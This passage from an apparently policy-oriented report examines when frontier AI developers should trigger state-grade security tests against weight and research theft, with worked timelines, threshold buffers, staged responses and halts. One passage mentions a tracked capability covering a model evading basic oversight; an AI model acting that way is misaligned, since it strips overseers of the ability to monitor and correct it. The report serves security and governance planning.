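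Distillation is different from taking the weights, though officials have called it stealing. A distilled model learns to imitate some of what the original does, and its developer still has to pay for training. The original model's developer can limit distillation by closing accounts and restricting outputs. A state-grade test of that company's networks and buildings might miss distillation, because the people doing it use the service much as customers do.

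How much Chinese developers gain from distillation is uncertain. In July 2026, Transformer pointed out that nobody knew how much of Kimi's advanced ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own skill. In November, a joint congressional report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depended on capabilities extracted from American models. If the report is right, blocking distillation would leave open-weight models further behind and make American developers' weights more attractive to steal. Those developers would then need to protect their weights better, because distillation would no longer be available as an easier alternative to theft.

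The attacks on Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, came closer to weight theft. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, reports that hackers used Fireworks' internal credentials to enter customer accounts in early October and gained access to some confidential data and partly built models. In a separate attack on 24 October, someone broke into a cloud provider that housed the company's servers and obtained tens of thousands of files. Investigators had not identified those responsible for the second attack, and neither breach is known to have exposed a frontier developer's weights. But the attacks show why a test may need to include the other companies that store or run a developer's models.

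### Access before the model exists

A state can start breaking into an AI developer before the developer has a model worth stealing. An engineer recruited in 2026 might help run the computers that hold a much more powerful model in 2028, and malicious code hidden in a network device could stay there just as long. Keeping such access may cost little compared with the eventual value of the weights, so a state might prepare for a theft before it is sure it will want one.

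In February 2024, US agencies warned that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. If a group broke into an AI developer's network five years before a model was finished, it would already be inside before any trigger based on the finished model could apply.

Jacob Coxon, who worked on model training at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, believes China already has spies at both companies. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* reports that he put his confidence at 90%. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. Coxon's job did not involve investigating espionage, and his figure is an estimate rather than evidence of a particular spy. Treating Chinese researchers in general with suspicion would also do harm, because researchers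 from China make up 38% of leading AI specialists working in the United States, by the think tank MacroPolo's count.

A red team could fail to break into a company and not discover that someone else had got in three years earlier. The company would therefore also have to search for existing intruders, inspect old equipment and recheck people who already have access. If it fixed only the weak points that the red team used, a hidden intruder might keep a separate way in and copy the next model when training ended.

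### Stealing research ideas without the weights

A thief can also benefit long before the valuable model exists by stealing the ideas that will go into it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these ideas algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and know-how that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to build. Unlike stolen weights, which provide a working model immediately, a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it, but it can improve several generations of models. Their example is training models on people's judgements of which answers are better. Someone who had stolen this method before its publication would not have gained a finished model, but could have made every language model they built afterwards more useful.

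Better methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, two years of progress would reduce the compute needed by

2^(24/8) = 8 times.

Suppose a developer needs Liang's 200,000 chips with its present methods, but steals ideas worth two years of progress. Its 16,000 chips could then do the work of 128,000. To do the work of all 200,000, it would need ideas worth about 29 months of progress. These assumptions are generous because some methods work better on some chips than on others, and engineers need time to put stolen ideas into practice. But they show why a state with too few chips might prefer the ideas to the weights.

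Ideas are also harder to contain than weights. Weights are large files that a company can keep on a few guarded systems, but a valuable insight may fit in a few sentences and be known to dozens of people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways someone could obtain such an insight, compared with 38 attack vectors for weights in RAND's earlier study. The 20 experts they consulted rated spying through people and other risks from staff and working practices as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. An employee might reveal something important in a conference talk or at a party without meaning to help an attacker.

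The report therefore defines five insight security levels, based on the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. The first two mostly require good ordinary security. The third adds formal classification of information and a programme to detect insider threats. At the fourth and fifth, a company might have to split research among isolated teams, vet staff to government standards and restrict researchers' travel and communications. These restrictions would probably disrupt research more than guarding a central set of weights would, since researchers improve ideas by discussing them.

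The levels describe the protection a company would need against a given attacker. They don't specify which level a company should adopt or require a state-grade test. A company may reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its ideas at only the second if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. A red team that tried only to copy the weights wouldn't test that judgement, and a state might already have the methods for building the next model.

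## Which triggers give warning early enough

A trigger comes early enough if the warning time, *W*, is at least as long as the preparation time, *P*. The difference between them is the margin:

*M* = *W* − *P*

A positive margin means the defences are ready with time to spare, while a negative one gives the number of months during which a state would want the weights before the defences were ready. Nobody outside a foreign government can observe when it decides that a theft is worth such an operation, so any calculation of *W* has to assume a date. Comparing two assumed dates on an invented timeline shows how much the choice affects *W*.

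### One model, from hardware order to release

As before, suppose that preparation takes ten months for a developer with secure buildings and hardware ready, and 46 months for one that has built nothing. The ten months consist of six to move its work into those facilities and one each to arrange the test, run it, make repairs and retest.

The timeline starts when the developer orders a computing cluster. Training begins 18 months later and lasts five months. Staff then use the model for two months before its release, in line with the America First Policy Institute's estimate of how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Each pair of margins is in months, with the prepared developer's first and the unprepared developer's second.

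| Month | Event that could serve as the trigger | Margins if the weights become valuable at release | Margins if they become valuable when internal use begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| −24 | A fixed date arrives | +40 / +4 | +38 / +2 |
| 0 | The developer orders the cluster | +16 / −20 | +14 / −22 |
| 15 | The developer tells the government about the planned run | +1 / −35 | −1 / −37 |
| 18 | Training begins | −2 / −38 | −4 / −40 |
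| 21 | Evaluators find a warning sign in a checkpoint | −5 / −41 | −7 / −43 |
| 22 | The run passes the compute threshold | −6 / −42 | −8 / −44 |
| 23 | Training ends | −7 / −43 | −9 / −45 |
| 24 | Evaluators report on the finished model; internal use begins | −8 / −44 | −10 / −46 |
| 25 | The government gets access and designates the model | −9 / −45 | −11 / −47 |
| 26 | The developer releases the model | −10 / −46 | −12 / −48 |
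| 27 | The developer confirms three months of faster research | −11 / −47 | −13 / −49 |

For example, the government learns of the planned run in month 15, eleven months before release. The prepared developer needs ten months, so its margin is +1 month. The unprepared developer needs 46, so its margin is −35 months.

No event in the model's history comes early enough for the unprepared developer. Even if it starts work on the day it orders the cluster, it finishes 20 months after release. The fixed date works only because the example sets it two years before the order, and one year before would be too late.

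The prepared developer has ample time if it starts work when it orders the cluster, and just enough if it starts when it reports the training run. Any trigger at or after the start of training comes too late.

If the value date is two months earlier, at the start of internal use, only the margin for notice of the planned run changes from positive to negative, because that notice now comes a month late. Reporting the run six months before training instead of three would make the margin +2 months. The warning time for designation also becomes negative, since internal use begins a month before the government gets access. Preparation cannot make that trigger early enough, though it would still help if the NSA judged a checkpoint instead.

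A developer already working under SL5 would need only the four months for the test and repairs. Its checkpoint result would come a month early if the weights became valuable at release, or a month late if they became valuable when internal use began.

A state might also take time after release to recognize the model's value. If it took six months, the checkpoint result would give the prepared developer a margin of +1. Counting on that delay would be unwise, because a spy already inside the company could report on the model before its release.

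Late triggers can still help protect later models, because the test covers the company's defences. If the developer releases a stronger successor a year later, the evaluation report in month 24 comes 14 months before that release, four more than the prepared developer needs. The first model's weights remain exposed in the meantime.

### Checking the example against 2026

OpenAI took almost seven months to go from its first model rated High for cybersecurity to its first rated Critical, GPT-6 Astra. If the High rating had been the trigger and the weights had become worth stealing at Critical, the prepared developer would have been about 3 months late and the unprepared developer about 39 months late. Only a company already working under SL5 would have had time to spare.

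Anthropic's index of the research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Nobody has established that 26% is the point at which a state would want the weights, but the figures can show how low a research trigger might have to be. If the share grew by a constant percentage each month, starting from 1%, then ten months before reaching 26% it would have been

26% / 26^(10/6) ≈ 0.1%.

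No company could reliably distinguish 0.1% from zero. If the share rose by the same number of points each month, it would not have started rising ten months before August. Either way, a trigger based on this index could not have given the prepared developer ten months' warning of the level reached in August.

### How the triggers compare

| Trigger | Earliest moment anyone can see it | Who sees it first | Can an outsider confirm it? | How a developer could avoid it | Likely error |
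|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | When the developer plans the run or orders hardware | The developer, then its suppliers | Yes, from hardware and usage records | Use more efficient methods or distillation, or argue about which operations count | False alarm; it can also miss an efficient model |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | When evaluators test a checkpoint | The developer's evaluators | Only with access to the model and the tests | Test with too little effort, or read an unclear score generously | Late alarm |
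| AI R&D automation | When an earlier model starts to contribute to research | The developer's research managers | Only with access to internal records | Reclassify tasks, or credit people with leading the work | Late alarm |
| Designation by an agency | When an agency learns of a foreign plan, or a developer asks about an unfinished model | The agency | Only with security clearance | Decline to submit the model, or keep it for internal use | Late alarm |
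| Fixed date | When the government and developers agree on it | Everyone involved | Yes | Ask for a postponement, or offer an unimportant site for testing | False alarm |

Compute and a fixed date are the easiest triggers for an outsider to confirm. They also come earliest and are the most likely to start a test that turns out to be unnecessary. Evaluations and research measurements provide more information about the model but depend on access that the developer controls.

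How many false alarms to accept is partly a value judgement. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung explain that a regulator should set a stricter threshold if it is more worried about harm, and a looser one if it is more worried about lost benefits. Google makes this trade-off openly in its cyber policy. It acknowledges that states with ample resources might want a model that greatly helps attackers, but recommends security only slightly above SL2. It expects automated defences to limit the damage from a theft and thinks stronger security would hold back innovation too much.

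### Setting the threshold below the dangerous level

A developer can gain time by acting on a weaker sign of danger. When a model reaches one of Google's alert thresholds, the company assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level and prepares a response. If the danger still seems distant, the company may respond by changing the alert threshold. This is sensible after a false alarm, but a company in a hurry could also do it to put off expensive work.

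Google may also wait until a model reaches the dangerous level to choose specific protections, because it cannot always predict which ones will suit models beyond the current frontier. Any time it spends choosing adds to *P*.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind updated an earlier announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025) to add lower thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm. Another covers a model's ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight. Google recommends no RAND-based security level for either, so crossing either does not start work on protection against states, and neither requires a state-grade test.

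Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about tenfold for training compute. If regulators expect danger at 10^26 operations, they would put the threshold at 10^25. With training compute growing fourfold a year, a developer would take

ln 10 / ln 4 ≈ 1.66 years, or about 20 months,

to cross the buffer. That is twice the prepared developer's ten months. But Heim and Koessler propose the buffer to allow for better techniques after pre-training, which can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. If such techniques deliver a tenfold gain, they use up the whole buffer and leave no time for security work. Improving efficiency in pre-training would shrink it further.

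A buffer measured in test scores can disappear even faster. METR's template uses tests that are easy to run to decide when to begin fuller evaluations, and sets the passing marks well below human experts' scores. On one example test, about biology laboratory protocols, it lists scores of 79% for human experts, 57.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 73.1% for o1-preview. OpenAI released the two models about four months apart in 2024. A threshold of 60% would have been well below the experts' score and just above GPT-4o's, but o1-preview passed it and came within six points of the experts.

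Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, set a threshold of 50% on a coding test called LiveCodeBench. According to METR, if a model passes it, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned protections to its policy before substantial further development. If those evaluations are not ready, Magic must stop developing the model. The threshold was close to the frontier at the time, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.8%. Because passing it only starts the work of measuring danger, a government that used it as a trigger would have to allow for the time Magic needed to write and run the evaluations.

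### Testing at regular intervals

A low threshold gives less warning if nobody tests the model until months after it crosses the threshold. Several developers therefore promise to evaluate their models at set intervals. METR reports that Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to do so every quarter, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. Microsoft looks for early signs during and after pre-training, before deployment, and at least every six months. The EU's Code of Practice asks for lighter model evaluations at suitable points, which a developer may define by time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access.

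The threshold must be far enough below the danger to cover both the preparation time and the interval between evaluations, *I*. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, the necessary buffer is

*B* = 9^((*P* + *I*) / 12).

With six-monthly evaluations, the prepared developer needs a buffer of 9^(16/12), or about 19, so the threshold must be set at one-nineteenth of the effective compute at which the developer expects danger. Quarterly evaluations reduce the buffer to about 11. The unprepared developer needs a buffer of almost 14,000 with six-monthly evaluations. A threshold that low would apply to models many generations behind the frontier, and almost every developer would already have crossed it.

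Some policies make the interval between assessments depend on progress. In version 3.0 of its policy, Google promised a new assessment when a model gained meaningful new capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that the frequency of assessments should not depend on noticing a jump in capabilities, because by then the jump may be too large to prepare for. It also criticises Google for not defining the safety buffer meant to determine how often the company ran evaluations.

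A weakness of calendar rules is that their coverage depends on how fast capabilities improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of leading companies' safety and security practices, uses a twelve-month threshold to help define frontier AI. It acknowledges that this could cover very few systems if general capability scores rise more slowly, or very many if they rise faster. It therefore recommends making any legal threshold easy to change.

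Reports published on a regular schedule also may not measure capabilities the same way each time. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, but says AI is developing too quickly to specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. An outside team could therefore plan around the publication dates without knowing in advance which result would trigger its testing.

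### Forecasting the next model

A trigger based on a good forecast could come before training starts. Under METR's template, a company uses scaling laws to estimate the training compute needed to cross each threshold. It discusses the estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months and periodically tells its chief executive and staff when a threshold may be near. This could give the prepared developer its ten months if the forecast is accurate. If forecasts often predict the crossing six months too late, the company needs to act when the predicted crossing is still 16 months away.

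Heim and Koessler explain why it is hard to predict a model's capabilities accurately. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but its capabilities can appear to jump even when loss improves steadily. Part of the jump may come from the measurement, since many tests count only completely correct answers.

Consider an attack with 20 steps, in which the model has the same chance of success at each one and a single failure ends the attempt:

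- At 80% reliability per step, the model completes 0.8^20, or about 1% of attacks.
- At 90%, it completes about 12%.
- At 95%, it completes about 36%.

Evaluators would see a model's improvement coming if they measured each step of an attack, rather than counting only completed attacks and seeing almost nothing until the danger suddenly appeared. Heim and Koessler warn that finding the right gradual measure is hard, and that a real attack may allow the model to recover from mistakes or try another route.

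OpenAI says, in a passage quoted by METR, that it will assess a checkpoint of an unfinished model if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk during development. This directs effort towards the most worrying models, but if a forecast wrongly predicts that a model is safe, OpenAI might skip the test that would have revealed the mistake. A government relying on such forecasts would want to see all of them, including those that predicted no danger, and to compare old forecasts with what later models could do.

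### Starting the work in stages

Waiting for one strong signal wastes the months when weaker signals are available. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, like Heim and Koessler, would check compute first and capability thresholds second. They do not call for nation-state-grade security testing, but the same sequence can be used to trigger it.

In the invented timeline, the prepared developer could begin moving its work into secure facilities when it reports the planned run in month 15. It would finish the move in month 21, when the checkpoint result arrived and triggered the test. The test takes four months including repairs, so it would end in month 25. The margin would be +1 month if the weights became valuable at release and −1 if they became valuable when internal use began. If the government and the developer also arranged the test during the move, they would save another month, and the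 margins would be +2 and 0. Waiting for the checkpoint result before doing anything gave −5 and −7.

The sequence does not rescue the unprepared developer. Even if its cluster order started the construction work, it would finish everything in month 46.

Acting in stages also makes sense when the early steps cost less. If *q* is the probability that waiting would let a state steal the weights, *C* the cost of acting and *L* the loss from a theft, acting is worthwhile when

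*q* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose a theft would cost 1,000 times as much as arranging a test in advance and 50 times as much as carrying out the full test attack. Arranging the test is then worthwhile once the probability of theft reaches 0.1%, and carrying it out is worthwhile at 2%. These ratios are invented, and the formula assumes that each step would prevent the theft. Heim and Koessler suggest that a company could relax its precautionary security after showing that its model was safe enough, which would also make a false alarm less expensive.

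Testing in stages can miss a dangerous model at the first stage. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, starts with inexpensive tests. METR explains that if a G42 model scores below another company's model that is known to be under a danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is under the threshold too. G42 does an in-depth evaluation only if the first tests cannot rule out danger. This saves effort, but a model with an unusual specialist ability might do poorly on the first tests and never get the in-depth evaluation.

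The same problem arises if a test requires both a compute signal and a bad evaluation result. Suppose each signal catches 90% of the models that matter and falsely flags 10% of the rest, and that their errors are unrelated.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | False alarms among other models |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for both signals | 81% | 1% |
| Act on either signal | 99% | 19% |

A government could begin cheap preparations when either training compute or an evaluation result raises concern, and start the test attack after a bad evaluation result, regardless of compute. Errors in the two signals may be related, because a company that hides a training run can also withhold its evaluation results.

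### Estimating the risk of theft directly

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also consider risk thresholds, which state how likely a harm of a given size may be before someone must act. US aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, by deciding what risk is acceptable, modeling how the harm could happen, and then finding the capability at which the risk becomes too high.

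A regulator might accept a 1% chance per year that a leading state steals a developer's weights. If an OC5 operation against that developer had a 50% chance of success, the risk would reach that limit when the annual chance of an attempt rose to 2%. The regulator could then ask which capabilities would make an attempt that likely, and set the trigger early enough for the defences to be ready by then.

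Nobody can estimate those probabilities reliably, since companies and governments each hold only part of the information, and companies would have a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest, as one remedy, dividing the estimate among separate assessors. For a theft of model weights, one assessor could estimate the chance that a state attacks, another the chance that it gets in, and a third the chance that it copies the weights before anyone notices. Each would have less opportunity to steer the final result. For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them.

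### Halting when the warning is too short

If a trigger comes late, a developer can still gain time by delaying the model. A halt of *H* months before the weights become valuable changes the margin to

*M* = *W* + *H* − *P*.

After the checkpoint result in month 21, the prepared developer would need to halt for five months to be ready by release, or seven to be ready for internal use. The unprepared developer would need to halt for 41 or 43 months, respectively. Even the shortest of these halts would be far longer than OpenAI's pauses in August 2026.

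METR's template gives a company four weeks from the start of a full evaluation to confirm that its security matches the model's capabilities. A company that can't do so must halt frontier development until it can. In the example, training would stop in month 22, a month before the model was finished.

Companies may refuse to halt if they believe rivals already have equally dangerous models. Painter describes an escape clause for this in METR's early proposals. A developer could continue if it thought stopping would make matters worse, but it would have to notify the authorities, argue for government intervention, and tell its employees and the public that the danger was no longer hypothetical. The notification could trigger a state-grade test, but the test would probably finish after the model was already worth stealing.

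Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite shows how hard it is to rely on a developer's promise to halt. GovAI thinks a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain commitments it won't honor, but worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.
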